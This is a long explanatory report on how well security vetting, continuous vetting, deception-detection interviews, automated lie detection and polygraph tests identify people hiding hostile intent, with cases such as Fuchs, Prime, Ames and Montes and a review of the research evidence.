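Britain built its vetting system after a spy had passed its earlier checks. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British atomic programme, confessed in January 1950 that he had given secrets to the Soviet Union. Officials had cleared him mainly by checking security files for anything against him. Later that year, ministers approved a more active inquiry called positive vetting. Pressure from Washington and the flight of two British diplomats, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, to the Soviet bloc in 1951 led the government to announce a stricter version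 in January 1952. Candidates now had to fill in a questionnaire and name referees, and investigators inquired into their lives.

Developed Vetting, which replaced positive vetting in the 1990s, is the main British clearance for regular access to top secret material. Officials check criminal, credit and Security Service (MI5) records and review the candidate's finances. A vetting officer interviews the candidate at length about family, relationships, money, drink and drugs, and may also interview referees. The British list of criteria is shorter than the American one but uses similar proxies, such as vulnerability to pressure, dishonesty and unreliability.

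Geoffrey Prime's case was a direct test of positive vetting, because he already intended to spy when vetting officers examined him. He offered his services to the Soviet Union in 1968 while serving in the Royal Air Force in Berlin, then joined GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and passed vetting. His spying came to light only in 1982, after he had left GCHQ, when police arrested him for sexual attacks on girls and his wife told them he had been a spy. The case shows that a long inquiry into a man's life can miss a commitment he has already made, though one case cannot establish how often vetting misses an infiltrator.

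### Checking people after they are cleared

Most known spies turned to spying after joining, so the checks that follow a clearance may matter more than the first one. Americans with a Top Secret clearance used to face a reinvestigation every five years, and those with a Secret clearance usually every ten. In between, agencies relied mainly on people to report their own problems. Lang (2022), who directed PERSEREC, writes in *Seven (Science-Based) Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* that some convicted spies saw the gap as a five-year opportunity, and that some stepped up their espionage and planned to leave the government before the next reinvestigation. Lang takes this as a reason to check continuously. The plans to leave also suggest that reinvestigations worried at least some spies.

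Continuous vetting is central to Trusted Workforce 2.0, a government reform launched in 2018. Computers regularly search criminal, credit, court and other public records, as well as records of foreign travel, suspicious financial activity and terrorism. The FBI's Rap Back service, for example, alerts an agency when a new criminal record matches a cleared person's fingerprints. Luckey and colleagues point out that most of this information is similar to what investigators reviewed before, and that the main change is how often someone looks at it. In June 2026 DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions.

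When an alert arrives, staff confirm that it concerns the right person and check whether the agency already knew about the problem. If the matter looks serious, an investigator gathers more facts and an adjudicator applies the same 13 guidelines. The adjudicator also considers whether the person reported the problem, answered questions truthfully and sought help. In the meantime, the adjudicator must also consider whether to suspend the person's access.

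DCSA had about 4.18 million people in continuous vetting in fiscal year 2025. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted in 2025 that the council reported it had enrolled everyone in national security posts. By June 2026, 78 percent of the whole vetted workforce, including people in less sensitive jobs, was enrolled. The council aims to enrol everyone by September 2028.

Problems should surface much earlier than they used to. Periodic reinvestigation would have taken an average of two and a half years to find an arrest on a five-year cycle, or five years on a ten-year cycle. An automated check can find it within days or weeks. These are upper limits on the time saved, because some people reported their own arrests and some colleagues reported them. Neither of the council's spring 2026 reports includes a measured average.

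Finding a problem early helps only if someone acts on it. The CIA knew of Aldrich Ames's unexplained wealth more than four years before his arrest, but was slow to follow it up. Similar delays could occur on a larger scale under continuous vetting. Between April and June 2026, the number of alert cases waiting for DCSA to investigate rose from 9,000 to 27,000. Jamison (2026) reports in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that DCSA has had trouble contacting some of the people who trigger alerts. A contractors' representative complained that unresolved alerts had kept staff from moving to new posts.

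The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a recent quarter and took an average of 13 days to review them. It rated 92 percent low risk, 6 percent medium and 2 percent (about 10,000 alerts) high. Agencies evidently count alerts differently. DCSA vets more than four million people, yet it has never recorded more than 180,000 alerts in a quarter.

No official figure exists for the share of alerts that lead to a warning, a suspension or a revoked clearance. The Performance Accountability Council calls DCSA's alerts "actionable" if they are new rather than already reported, so an alert about an old parking debt could count even if it leads to no action. In September 2026 DCSA was still collecting information on how its staff resolve alerts.

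Government reviewers have praised the idea of continuous vetting more than its results. Agencies surveyed by GAO said it had reduced risk and saved money, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Report Says Trusted Workforce 2.0 Caused Enhancements, Challenges*, but they were giving opinions of a programme they run themselves. Luckey and colleagues called the effectiveness of such programmes "somewhat obscure" in 2019, when most had published no results. In 2026 the Performance Accountability Council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" because delays in improving continuous vetting had limited its effect.

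The change may also make hidden motives harder to find. Investigators used to interview some cleared people regularly as part of reinvestigations. According to NISPPAC (2026), a committee that advises the government on security at its contractors, the Department of Energy now reinvestigates only after an alert or other questionable information. Automated checks can find an arrest or a default sooner than an interviewer could, but they don't involve asking colleagues whether someone has changed, so a spy with no money troubles or arrests may face fewer questions than before.

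### Who is refused, and why

Perry Russell-Hunter, who directs the Defense Department's office for clearance hearings and appeals, told the committee in March 2026 that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end in a favourable decision. The figure probably leaves out people who withdrew, or who never applied because they expected to fail, so it is a poor measure of how many people the process keeps away.

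Agencies don't publish a full breakdown of the grounds for denials and revocations. Money problems, such as unpaid debts and taxes, are the most common issue in the appeals office's published decisions on contractors, but those decisions cover only people who contested their cases. Lang cites DCSA data showing that 5 in every 100,000 people are denied or lose a clearance solely for a psychological reason.

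A refusal is therefore almost no evidence of hostile intent. Lang compares just over 200 convicted spies since the Second World War with more than 20 million clearance holders, a rate of about one in 100,000. At that rate, even if every future spy were among the 2 percent of people whom adjudicators turn down, only one in 2,000 of those refused would be a spy. If there were ten times as many spies as courts have convicted, the figure would be one in 200. The process can still be worthwhile if it keeps out careless or corrupt people.

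### Does adjudication predict betrayal?

No published study appears to test whether the 13 guidelines, applied when people first seek a clearance, predict who will later betray their country. Studies of known spies count how many had debts or drank heavily, which doesn't show how well the guidelines predict betrayal. Lang writes that researchers and officials have struggled for decades to turn words like "trustworthiness" into valid and reliable vetting practices, and that no model has yet been shown to predict when a particular person will attempt a harmful act.

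Such a study would be hard to do. Adjudicators turn away the people who worry them most, so nobody learns what those people would have done with access. Spies are also too rare for reliable comparisons. Suppose researchers followed a million cleared people, of whom ten eventually spied, and suppose a tenth of the million had debts when they were cleared. If debt tripled the risk, the researchers should expect two or three of the ten spies to have been in debt, compared with one if debt made no difference. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. Researchers could study security violations, which are far more common, but a guideline that predicts violations such as leaving a safe unlocked might not predict espionage.

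It also matters whether two adjudicators would reach the same decision on the same file. Agencies could test this cheaply by giving copies of old files to several adjudicators who don't know the original outcome, but no results of such a test seem to be public. The nearest published figure concerns statements of reasons, which set out the government's case for refusing or revoking a clearance. Russell-Hunter's office reviewed 1,024 of them over a year and rejected 90, about one in eleven, because they were factually or legally inaccurate. Those errors were in cases already heading for refusal, and nobody reviews approvals in the same way, even though any undetected spy would be among the people approved.

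Defenders of the process point to effects that a prediction study would miss, such as deterrence. Someone who wants to infiltrate an agency has to expect months of inquiry and may look for an easier route. Very few known spies joined in order to spy. This could be because vetting keeps infiltrators out, because few people ever try, or because those who succeed are hard to catch.

The process also makes the engineer harder to blackmail or bribe. If she tells investigators about an affair, a foreign intelligence officer can no longer threaten to reveal it to her employer. If she arranges to repay her debts, she has less reason to accept his money. These benefits don't require anyone to detect an intention, and they are probably the strongest part of the defence. But they do little to stop someone who offers secrets out of conviction or resentment.

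The third benefit is that the form and interview lead many people to disclose drug use, debts or foreign contacts that aren't in any database. But the threat of punishment for lying can backfire. Lang notes that some people hide mental health treatment because they fear for their clearance. The treatment was harmless, but the lie is itself a security concern, so investigators who look for dishonesty will find frightened people as well as dangerous ones.

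People who fail a clearance investigation seldom get access to anything worth stealing, so most known spies would have passed one even if the process kept out nine would-be spies in ten. Critics often point out that most known spies passed, but this is weaker evidence against the process than it sounds. Lang goes further and argues that investigators were right to clear nearly all the known spies, because the spies formed their intention later. He counts one exception among more than 200, Ana Montes. Jaros and colleagues counted nine in a smaller sample, so the number depends on what counts as joining with hostile intent. Investigators cleared Montes even though she already intended to spy, as British investigators did with Prime.

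Critics also argue that vetting can check what people have done and how honestly they describe it, but not what they intend to do. This argument is harder to answer. An applicant who has already decided to help another country may have no debts, arrests or known foreign contacts, and can answer almost every question truthfully. She has to lie only about her loyalty and her plans, and the investigator has no record to check those answers against.

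## Can an interviewer or observer tell that someone is hiding an intention?

When an applicant lies about his loyalty and no record contradicts him, the interviewer can judge him only by his words and manner. Psychologists have tested in experiments whether people can spot lies this way since at least 1941, and most of the results are discouraging.

### Judging by eye and ear

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 published and unpublished works in which 24,483 people judged statements by 4,435 others. In a typical experiment, about 40 judges each considered one statement from each of 16 strangers. The statements lasted less than a minute, and half were lies. The judges had no special training or technical aids such as a polygraph. On average they were right 54 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent. They tended to believe people, so they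 recognised 61 percent of the truths but only 47 percent of the lies.

This is about 0.57 on the accuracy index A. Suppose interviewers with this ability ask all 10,000 employees in the earlier example whether they are spying, and the ten spies deny it. The interviewers would disbelieve about five of the spies and about 3,900 of the loyal employees. Being disbelieved would multiply the odds that someone is a spy by only 1.2.

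Professional experience doesn't seem to help. In 19 studies, professionals such as police officers, judges and job interviewers did no better than laypeople at assessing the same statements. Bond and DePaulo also looked for unusually talented individuals. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best individual scores were about 75 percent, no higher than the best that guessing would have produced among so many participants. An agency that picked its interviewers by their scores on such a test would mostly be picking people who had been lucky.

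Critics object that a student telling a small lie in a laboratory has much less to fear than a spy. Bond and DePaulo found mixed evidence that higher stakes make lies easier to detect. Experiments that varied the speakers' motivation found a small effect in that direction, but comparisons across all the studies did not. Motivated speakers looked less honest whether or not they were lying. Judges who saw only silent video believed 47 percent of them, compared with 54 percent of unmotivated speakers. A loyal applicant who badly needs the job may therefore look less honest because he is afraid of not being believed.

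The experiments also leave out most of what people use to uncover lies in ordinary life. Bond and DePaulo cite a survey in which people who described how they had discovered a lie rarely mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. Most had learned the truth days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else. The 54 percent figure therefore applies to interviewers who know nothing about the person in front of them, and an investigator with a full file may do better.

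### Why liars give so little away

A cue is anything in speech or behaviour that differs between liars and truth-tellers. In *Cues to Deception* (2003), DePaulo and colleagues collected 1,338 estimates of 158 cues and found that about three quarters had no reliable connection with lying. They measured each cue by *d*, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. The median *d* was about 0.10. At that size, a randomly chosen liar will show more of the cue than a randomly chosen truth-teller about 53 percent of the time. Eye contact was practically the same in both groups. Liars gave somewhat fewer details, with a *d* of 0.30, which means a randomly chosen truth-teller will give more details than a randomly chosen liar about 58 percent of the time. Even these estimates may be too high, because many samples were small and journals prefer to publish striking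 results.

Cues to deception are weak partly because liars and truth-tellers both want to be believed, and both may be nervous. Bond and DePaulo add that liars easily justify their own lies, so they feel less shame than observers expect. The imprisoned spies in Project Slammer, who didn't think of themselves as bad people, may have had little guilt to show. Many lies also take little effort, especially if the liar has prepared them or changes only one detail of a true story.

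Hartwig and Bond (2011) concluded in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* that people miss lies mainly because the cues are weak, which training cannot fix. They compared the cues that go with people's judgements to the cues that go with actual lies, and the two sets matched quite closely. People around the world believe that liars avoid eye contact and act nervously (Levine, 2018), but their judgements depend more on whether a story sounds uncertain or confused, which is among the better evidence available.

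Defenders of behavioural observation reply that an expert looks for several cues together. One such combination failed when Leanne ten Brinke, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, tried it on new cases, according to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*. She had first studied high-stakes public appeals, some of them made by people who turned out to be murderers. In those appeals, four signs, including a raised eyebrow and tentative words such as "maybe", together identified the liars with 90 percent accuracy. With few cases and many possible signs, some combination will nearly always fit the cases that researchers already have.

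Levine, a communication researcher, has a different explanation for why people miss lies. According to his truth-default theory (Levine, 2014), people assume that others are honest and usually don't consider deception until something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive, a contradiction or a warning from a third party. Experimenters remove this obstacle when they ask participants to look for lies. Without such a prompt, Levine writes in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, accuracy at spotting lies as people tell them "approaches zero". He considers the default useful because most of what people hear is true and constant suspicion would cause problems.

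Levine attributes the small margin above chance partly to a few transparent liars. If judges believe 61 percent of statements that give nothing away, and 13 percent of liars give themselves away, judges will catch 47 percent of lies, which matches what Bond and DePaulo found. A later analysis of more than 45,000 judgements found that some statements were easier to see through than others, but no group of people was consistently easy to read. This suggests that most liars may slip occasionally, rather than a few being consistently transparent. That is a reason to interview someone at length, although a foreign service that coaches its recruits will try to make such slips rarer.

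The psychologist Street disputes that people believe others by default. He argues that when cues are weak, people make an informed guess from what they know about the situation. On either account, an interviewer needs information from outside the conversation to do much better than chance.

### Lying about what one will do

Nearly all of these experiments concern lies about facts, past events or opinions. *Do True and False Intentions Differ in Level of Abstraction?* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2017) dates the first study of lies about intentions to 2011. It defines a true intention as a future act that someone claims they will perform and means to perform, and a false intention as one they claim they will perform but don't mean to. For example, a man at an airport states a false intention if he says he is flying to a conference but is really carrying money for a criminal group.

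A truthful person describing a past event can draw on memory, while a liar has to invent. When the event is in the future, both have to imagine it. Kleinberg, Verschuere and colleagues (2018), in *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, point out that people imagine future events in less detail than past ones, which may make the cues to deception even fainter. But someone who intends to do something has usually planned it and can remember the planning. Par Anders Granhag, Erik Mac Giolla, Aldert Vrij and others therefore began asking people how they had planned, expecting that liars would have prepared a story about their goal but not about how they came to it.

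In a typical experiment, half the participants plan a harmless errand. The other half plan a mock crime and prepare the errand as a cover story. An interviewer stops them all before they act and asks what they intend to do and how they planned it. Sooniste, Granhag and colleagues found in 2013 that truth-tellers described their planning in more detail than liars did.

*Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* (Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer, 2019) used a task closer to the insider problem. Liars planned to install a virus on a network computer, while truth-tellers planned to install presentation software. Both groups then answered expected and unexpected questions. They gave longer answers to the unexpected ones, but neither human coders nor software found the liars' answers less detailed or less plausible than the truth-tellers'. The paper also describes earlier findings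 on intentions as mixed.

Another possible cue is the mental image that people form when they plan something. Knieps, Granhag and Vrij (2014) found in *Been there before?* that more liars than truth-tellers denied having had such an image, and suggested that a person who reports none is very likely to be lying. That inference fails when liars are rare. If we assume that 30 percent of spies and 5 percent of loyal staff would deny having an image, the agency of 10,000 would flag about three spies and 500 loyal employees. Some people also have little or no visual imagery, whatever they are planning. The same researchers warned against taking a detailed description of a place as a sign of truth, because people can fill in a future scene from general knowledge.

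Other ideas have fared no better. Calderon and colleagues tested whether people describe false intentions more abstractly than true ones and found no such difference. *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions* (2015) reports that asking people to tell their story backwards did not help either. Telling a story backwards is supposed to be harder for liars, but the technique's usefulness depends on truth-tellers having a memory to work from.

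Concealed intent is probably even harder to detect in insiders. Participants in these experiments need a false errand to explain their presence, but an employee can truthfully say she is there to do her job. An engineer who means to copy design files on Friday may also mean to finish a report that day, and she can describe her plans for the report truthfully and in as much detail as an interviewer wants. If the interviewer asks directly whether she intends to misuse her access, she can deny it.

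### Interviewing with evidence

An interviewer who has evidence can check the interviewee's story against it. Granhag, Maria Hartwig and their colleagues developed a method called the strategic use of evidence, which relies on the interviewee not knowing what the interviewer knows. Suppose a computer log shows that the engineer copied the design files on a Sunday evening. Showing her the log at the start would let her invent an explanation that fits it.

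The interviewer instead begins by listing the innocent explanations, such as urgent work or a colleague using her account. He asks her to describe her weekend in her own words, without mentioning the log. He then asks questions that would bring out each innocent explanation if it were true: whether she was in the office, whether anyone else knows her password, and whether she has worked on that design recently. He reveals the evidence only after these questions, starting with something vague, such as information that she used the network on Sunday, and ending with the log itself. An innocent person has little reason to avoid the subject and will often mention the copying early. A guilty person is more likely to leave it out or deny it, then change the story as each piece of evidence appears.

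In the best-known test, which Hartwig and colleagues published in 2006, police trainees questioned students about a mock theft. Trainees who had learned the method judged 85 percent of the students correctly, compared with 56 percent for the others. In 2014 Hartwig, Granhag and Luke pooled the available studies and found that the method widened the gap between how often liars and truth-tellers contradicted the evidence. But the reviewers had helped to invent the method, and the evidence in laboratory studies is always accurate. In a real case, an honest employee may contradict the evidence because a log names the wrong user or because she has forgotten what she did that day.

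Clemens, Granhag and Strömwall adapted the method to intentions in 2011. Their interviewers had evidence about what participants had done while planning, and liars contradicted that evidence more often when the interviewers held it back. This could help with an insider who has started to prepare, but not with one who has made a decision and not yet done anything that leaves a trace.

### Making lying harder

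The cognitive approach, which Vrij and colleagues developed, does not need evidence. It assumes that lying often takes more mental effort than telling the truth. The interviewer first asks for a full account, and may then make the task harder, for example by asking for the story in reverse order. The interviewer may also encourage the person to say more, sometimes by playing a model statement, which is a recording of someone giving a very detailed account of another event. Finally, the interviewer asks questions the person is unlikely to have prepared for, such as where everyone sat at a meeting, and looks for gaps and contradictions.

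Vrij, Fisher and Blank pooled the experiments in 2017 and reported that this approach correctly classified 71 percent of people, compared with 56 percent for standard interviews. They reported 67 percent accuracy for lies and for truths separately, so the 71 percent must come from a somewhat different set of studies. Levine, Blair and Carpenter reexamined the analysis in 2018 and argued that confounded comparisons, unusual control groups and unreliable data had produced the apparent advantage. Vrij and his co-authors reanalysed the data and stood by their main result. Mac Giolla and Luke later looked only at judgements by human observers and found a smaller benefit.

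Many accuracy figures in this field may also be too high because researchers often test a rule for spotting liars on the same people they used to create it. They score statements for several cues, then use a computer to find the rule that best separates the liars from the truth-tellers. In small samples, some rule will do well by chance. Kleinberg, Arntz and Verschuere found in 2019 that 81 percent of recent studies reporting accuracy had used this procedure, and showed by simulation that it can make a useless method look valid. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing the rule on people whose statements weren't used to create it.

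The best results come from experienced interrogators who can ask whatever they like. In experiments that Levine and colleagues published in 2014, students had a chance to cheat in a trivia game, and a handful of experts then questioned them and judged nearly all of them correctly. Skilled questioners can therefore do better than 54 percent. But these experts were asking about a specific, recent act and could press for a confession, whereas a security officer who interviews an employee about her loyalty doesn't know whether she has anything to confess.

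### Two trials at airports

Airport security officers have to judge intentions quickly, among huge numbers of innocent people. Ormerod and Dando tested a conversational method in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2015), using paid volunteers who tried to pass through security at international airports with cover stories. The officers did not know which passengers were volunteers.

In the new method, controlled cognitive engagement, an agent starts a friendly conversation and asks an open question about the passenger's background or trip. The agent then asks about something the passenger should know if the answer is true. For example, the agent might ask a passenger who claims to work in a particular town how he gets to the office. The agent repeats this with other topics, watching for answers that become shorter, vaguer or inconsistent. Agents using the method detected 66 percent of the volunteers,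 while agents who looked for suspicious behaviour detected fewer than 5 percent.

This is good evidence that testing what people know works better than looking for signs of nerves, but it doesn't give an error rate for real screening. The volunteers were lying at the researchers' request, about lives they had not led. A professional smuggler may have used his cover story many times, and an infiltrator may really have the job he describes. The false positive rate is also uncertain, because nobody knows whether the ordinary passengers were hiding anything. An agent may have stopped someone who was hiding an affair and let through someone who was carrying drugs. Without a reliable false positive rate, an airport cannot use the 66 percent to work out how many innocent people it would stop for each dangerous one.

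The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had meanwhile adopted behaviour detection on a large scale. In its Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) programme, officers watched people in airport queues for signs of stress, fear or deception, and gave points for each sign. Passengers with enough points went through extra screening and questioning, and if officers were still worried about a passenger, they referred that person to the police.

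GAO reported in 2010 that the TSA had expanded SPOT across the country before establishing that it had a scientific basis. Officers had sent about 152,000 passengers for extra screening between 2004 and 2008, which led to some 1,100 arrests, many of them for immigration offences, outstanding warrants or false documents. At least 16 people later linked to terrorist plots had passed through airports that used SPOT. Nobody knows whether those 16 showed any of the signs, or how many people with hostile plans travelled in total, so we can't tell from these figures how many the officers missed.

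In 2013 GAO recommended that Congress and the TSA limit funding for the SPOT programme, which had reached about 900 million dollars since 2007. It cited research showing that people detect deception from behaviour little better than chance. It also found that the rate at which officers referred passengers varied widely between airports, which suggests they were applying the signs differently. At 49 airports over two years, about 61,000 referrals led to 365 arrests, or 0.6 percent. A study for the Department of Homeland Security had found that SPOT picked out high-risk travellers more often than random selection did, but GAO judged the study's design too flawed to establish this. The TSA then shortened its list to 36 signs, and in 2017 GAO found valid supporting evidence for only eight of them.

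### Automated lie detection

Software can compare far more features of speech and text than a person can, and it applies the same rule to everyone. *Looking for Lies* (RAND, 2022) tested software on interviews like those used for security clearances. Volunteers answered an interviewer's questions by video and text chat, and some were told to hide what they had read beforehand. The best model classified about three in four correctly. With only about 100 volunteers, chance alone could move that figure by eight points in either direction. The researchers also found that men and women used different words when lying, so a model could be less fair or less accurate for one sex than the other.

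Kleinberg, Verschuere and colleagues had participants write true or false statements about their weekend plans, and trained a program to tell them apart. It classified more than 80 percent correctly in the first experiment but 63 percent in a second one with new participants. If a program with 63 percent accuracy made errors equally often on liars and truth-tellers, it would flag about six of the ten spies in the agency of 10,000, along with some 3,700 loyal employees. The liars in the study also mentioned more people and places than the truth-tellers did, perhaps because they had prepared too well. Liars are usually expected to give less detail.

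Lies about an unfamiliar topic are even harder to detect. In *Verbal Lie Detection Using Large Language Models* (2023), Loconte and colleagues trained a language model on lies about opinions, personal memories and future plans. The model was right about 79 percent of the time when the test statements came from the same three collections. When they trained it on two topics and tested it on the third, its accuracy fell to roughly chance. It had apparently learned how people lie about particular subjects, and nobody has a large collection of real spies' statements about their loyalty to train a model on for security work.

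General-purpose language models can judge statements without such training, but they can be badly biased towards calling them lies. Markowitz and Levine tested them in 2025 on material from earlier experiments with human judges. The models correctly identified 85.8 percent of lies but only 19.5 percent of truths. With equal numbers of each, their accuracy would be about 53 percent, slightly below the human figure. A lie verdict would multiply the odds that someone is lying by less than 1.1. Newer models may be better at following a long interview and detecting contradictions that a tired interviewer misses, but only if the transcript contains checkable facts.

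Employers usually promise that a person will make the final decision, but this may not make the decision more accurate. In a 2021 study, Kleinberg and Verschuere tested a program that judged whether 1,640 people were telling the truth about their most significant non-work activity in the next seven days. The program was right 69 percent of the time by itself, but accuracy fell to about chance when human judges could overrule it.

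## How accurate are the polygraph and other physiological tests?

A polygraph records a person's breathing, blood pressure and sweating (measured by the skin's electrical conductance) while they answer questions. No known bodily response occurs only when people lie, so an examiner has to infer lying by comparing the person's responses to different questions.

### From a chart to a verdict

Suppose a classified file has gone missing and an examiner is testing the engineer who last opened it. In the comparison question test, the most widely used method, the examiner asks relevant questions, such as "Did you take that file?", and comparison questions, such as "Have you ever betrayed someone's trust?" Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) explain in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* that examiners design the comparison questions so that everyone will lie, or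 at least feel unsure of their answers. The engineer should respond more strongly to the relevant questions if she took the file, and to the comparison questions if she didn't.

The test usually has three questions of each kind, and the examiner repeats the series several times. In one common scoring method, the examiner scores each pair of responses from −3 to +3, with a negative score when the relevant question produced the stronger response. A total of +6 or more is a pass, −6 or less is a fail, and anything between is inconclusive.

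An innocent engineer may respond more strongly to the relevant question than to the others because she knows the result could end her career. Polygraph examiners argue that high stakes make the test more accurate, because liars have more to fear from being caught. The National Research Council pointed out in 2003 that truthful people may also fear a false accusation, and found too little evidence to tell which effect is larger. It called the theory behind the test quite weak.

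A test about the missing file concerns a specific incident, but in screening the examiner doesn't know of any particular offence and has to ask general questions, such as whether the engineer has had unauthorised foreign contacts. These resemble the comparison questions, so her responses to the two kinds of question may differ less. She may also be unsure what counts as a true answer.

### The 2003 review

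The National Research Council found 52 laboratory datasets, covering 3,099 examinations, that met its standards. Most came from mock crimes, and nearly all concerned specific incidents. The median accuracy index (A) was 0.86, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.81 and 0.91. When examiners set the threshold so that about 10 percent of truthful people failed, they caught from 43 to 100 percent of the liars, depending on the study. Newer studies were no more accurate than older ones.

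Only seven field studies met the standards, with 582 tests of real suspects in total. Their median A was 0.89, with a range from 0.71 to nearly 1. The committee thought both sets of figures probably overstated accuracy in practice. Laboratory researchers use well-maintained equipment and skilled examiners, and test people soon after a clear-cut event. In the field, examiners often know what the police suspect, which may influence how they run the test and read the charts. Medical tests also tend to do worse in general use than in their first trials.

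The committee concluded that tests about specific incidents can distinguish lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection", at least in people not trained to defeat them. It judged that accuracy in screening was almost certainly lower, so the earlier example of 10,000 employees, which assumed A = 0.90, overstates the test's accuracy.

### The few studies of screening

Only four studies of screening met the committee's standards. In one experiment, examiners missed 66 percent of the guilty participants. In a study of the Test for Espionage and Sabotage, which the US government developed for screening, examiners caught about 85 percent of the liars and wrongly failed about 22 percent of the truthful people. But the liars had been told to confess as soon as an examiner confronted them. If someone who failed did not confess, the examiner knew that the verdict was probably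 wrong and could look for a reason to drop that person from the study. Dropping such people would have made the false positive rate look lower than it was.

Some studies found that examiners could tell that a person had lied but couldn't reliably tell which answer was the lie. A spy who fails the test might therefore face an hour of questions about drug use, admit to something minor, and satisfy the examiner.

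The committee found only one study of real screening, and it did not meet the committee's standards. Examiners tested 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport about matters such as felonies, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use. The accuracy index, A, was 0.81, in the bottom quarter of the results the committee collected. Even if that figure is right, detecting someone who hides a bankruptcy may be quite different from detecting someone who plans to betray an employer.

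A more recent study used real screenings but had no independent record of who had lied. In *Building a second-opinion tool for classical polygraph*, Asonov, Krylov and colleagues (2023) trained a computer model to predict examiners' verdicts, using 2,094 recordings from staff and applicants at Sberbank, a Russian bank. The model's accuracy index was about 0.79 when it also had the person's age, sex and job. It did best on questions about criminal history (0.90) and much worse on whether people had broken any of the bank's internal rules (0.69). The researchers noted that the bank has hundreds of rule documents, so employees may not know whether they have broken one.

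The model also predicted verdicts better when its inputs included which examiner had given the test. This may be because some examiners are stricter, or because their equipment or the people they tested differed. *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research*, a reply to the researchers, objected that a second examiner's disagreement is only another opinion and doesn't show that the first examiner made an error. The study therefore shows how predictable examiners' verdicts are without showing how often they are right.

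### Why later reviews disagree

The American Polygraph Association, the largest professional body for examiners, estimated in its own 2011 survey that tests were 89 percent accurate for specific incidents and 85 percent accurate when they covered several issues, excluding inconclusive results. Honts and colleagues later pooled 138 datasets, 59 of which had appeared too late for the 2003 review. They found a correlation of 0.69 between test results and the truth, which they converted to an accuracy index of 0.91. Handler, one of the three researchers, worked for Converus, a company that sells an eye-based lie detection test. The analysis excluded broad pre-employment screening, so it provides little evidence about the use that matters most for finding hostile insiders.

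Critics had reached the opposite conclusion. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, argued that the quality of research had hardly changed since 2003, that the test's error rate was still unknown, and that supporters had misrepresented the National Research Council's findings. The two sides have fairly close numbers (0.86 and 0.91) but disagree mainly about whether the studies behind them can show how accurate the test is in real investigations.

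One reason for doubt is that most field studies rely on confessions to establish who was guilty, and the examination often helped to produce those confessions. Iacono used a thought experiment to show that this could make a worthless test look excellent. Suppose police investigate 400 crimes, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect, and the polygraph is no better than a coin toss. The examiner tests the two suspects in random order and stops when one fails. One in five of the guilty suspects who fail then confesses, and innocent suspects never confess. The guilty suspect fails in 150 cases and confesses in 30 of them. In 10 of those 30, the innocent suspect had already taken the test and passed. A researcher who studied only the results confirmed by confessions would have 30 guilty suspects who failed and 10 innocent suspects who passed, so all 40 results would be correct.

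*Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment* (2019), published in a journal for polygraph examiners, argued that Iacono had chosen his assumptions to produce the result he wanted. Real investigations are messier than his example, and police sometimes confirm guilt from evidence unrelated to the polygraph. The example shows that the bias could be large but doesn't establish its actual size.

Honts and colleagues point to two field studies that avoided this problem by testing pairs of people who contradicted each other, so one of them had to be lying. If the test is right with probability *p* for each person and its errors are independent, it should give the two people opposite results in *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of the pairs. That is 82 percent when *p* is 0.9 and 50 percent when the test is useless. The two studies found accuracy at least as high as the average field study did. This is some of the supporters'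 best evidence, but there are only two studies, and the calculation fails if an examiner already knows the other person's result.

Inconclusive results also make accuracy figures hard to compare. Honts and colleagues report that 86 percent of verdicts were correct in 11 studies with middling results. But examiners reached no verdict on 18 percent of the innocent people and 10 percent of the guilty. If the two groups were the same size, examiners gave the right answer in about 74 percent of all tests. The main measure Honts and colleagues use counts inconclusive results against the test, though less heavily than errors.

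Some agencies treat an inconclusive result as a sign of deception. According to Honts and colleagues, testimony in a criminal case described this as FBI policy, and Honts estimated that 83 percent of innocent people tested under the policy would be interrogated. Even if every guilty person were interrogated too, the odds that an interrogated person was guilty would be only 1.2 times the odds before the test.

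Honts and colleagues also found that the test was more accurate in the field than in experiments. They argued that laboratory studies underestimate its accuracy because participants have too little at stake. But selecting field cases by confession could produce the same gap, and in the experiments alone, giving participants an incentive did not significantly change accuracy.

### Spies who passed

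Aldrich Ames spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia while working at the CIA, and he passed both polygraph examinations the agency gave him during that time, in 1986 and 1991. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba while working at the Defense Intelligence Agency, passed one in 1994. Since spies can pass these examinations, passing one doesn't prove that someone isn't a spy.

People cite Ames and Montes because they passed, so their cases can't show how often spies pass the polygraph. If the test caught 80 percent of spies each time, three passes in three examinations would be very unlikely (1 in 125) for two spies chosen at random, but these two were not chosen at random. A spy who fails when applying for a job never becomes well known. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who spied for Russia, did badly in routine examinations in late 1995, which led to an investigation and his arrest a year later.

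Examinees may also try to defeat the test, and the National Research Council thought there was reason to worry that spies with professional help could succeed.

### Deterrence, admissions and other evidence

Agencies that use polygraphs often defend them on grounds besides accuracy. They say that the prospect of an examination deters wrongdoing, that people make admissions during it, and that the result is only one piece of evidence among several.

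The agencies' claim that polygraph examinations produce admissions has the most support, though most of it is anecdotal. People do admit things during examinations that they had left off their forms, but it is unclear whether they would admit as much in an equally long and searching interview without the machine. The National Research Council found no evidence that a real polygraph produces more admissions than a dummy machine that people believe to be real. In 1993 Roese and Jamieson pooled 31 psychology experiments with dummy machines and found that the machines led people to give less flattering answers about themselves. This supports the agencies' claim, but it also means that an examination can produce admissions without detecting lies. Tallies of admissions can also mislead if they include minor indiscretions.

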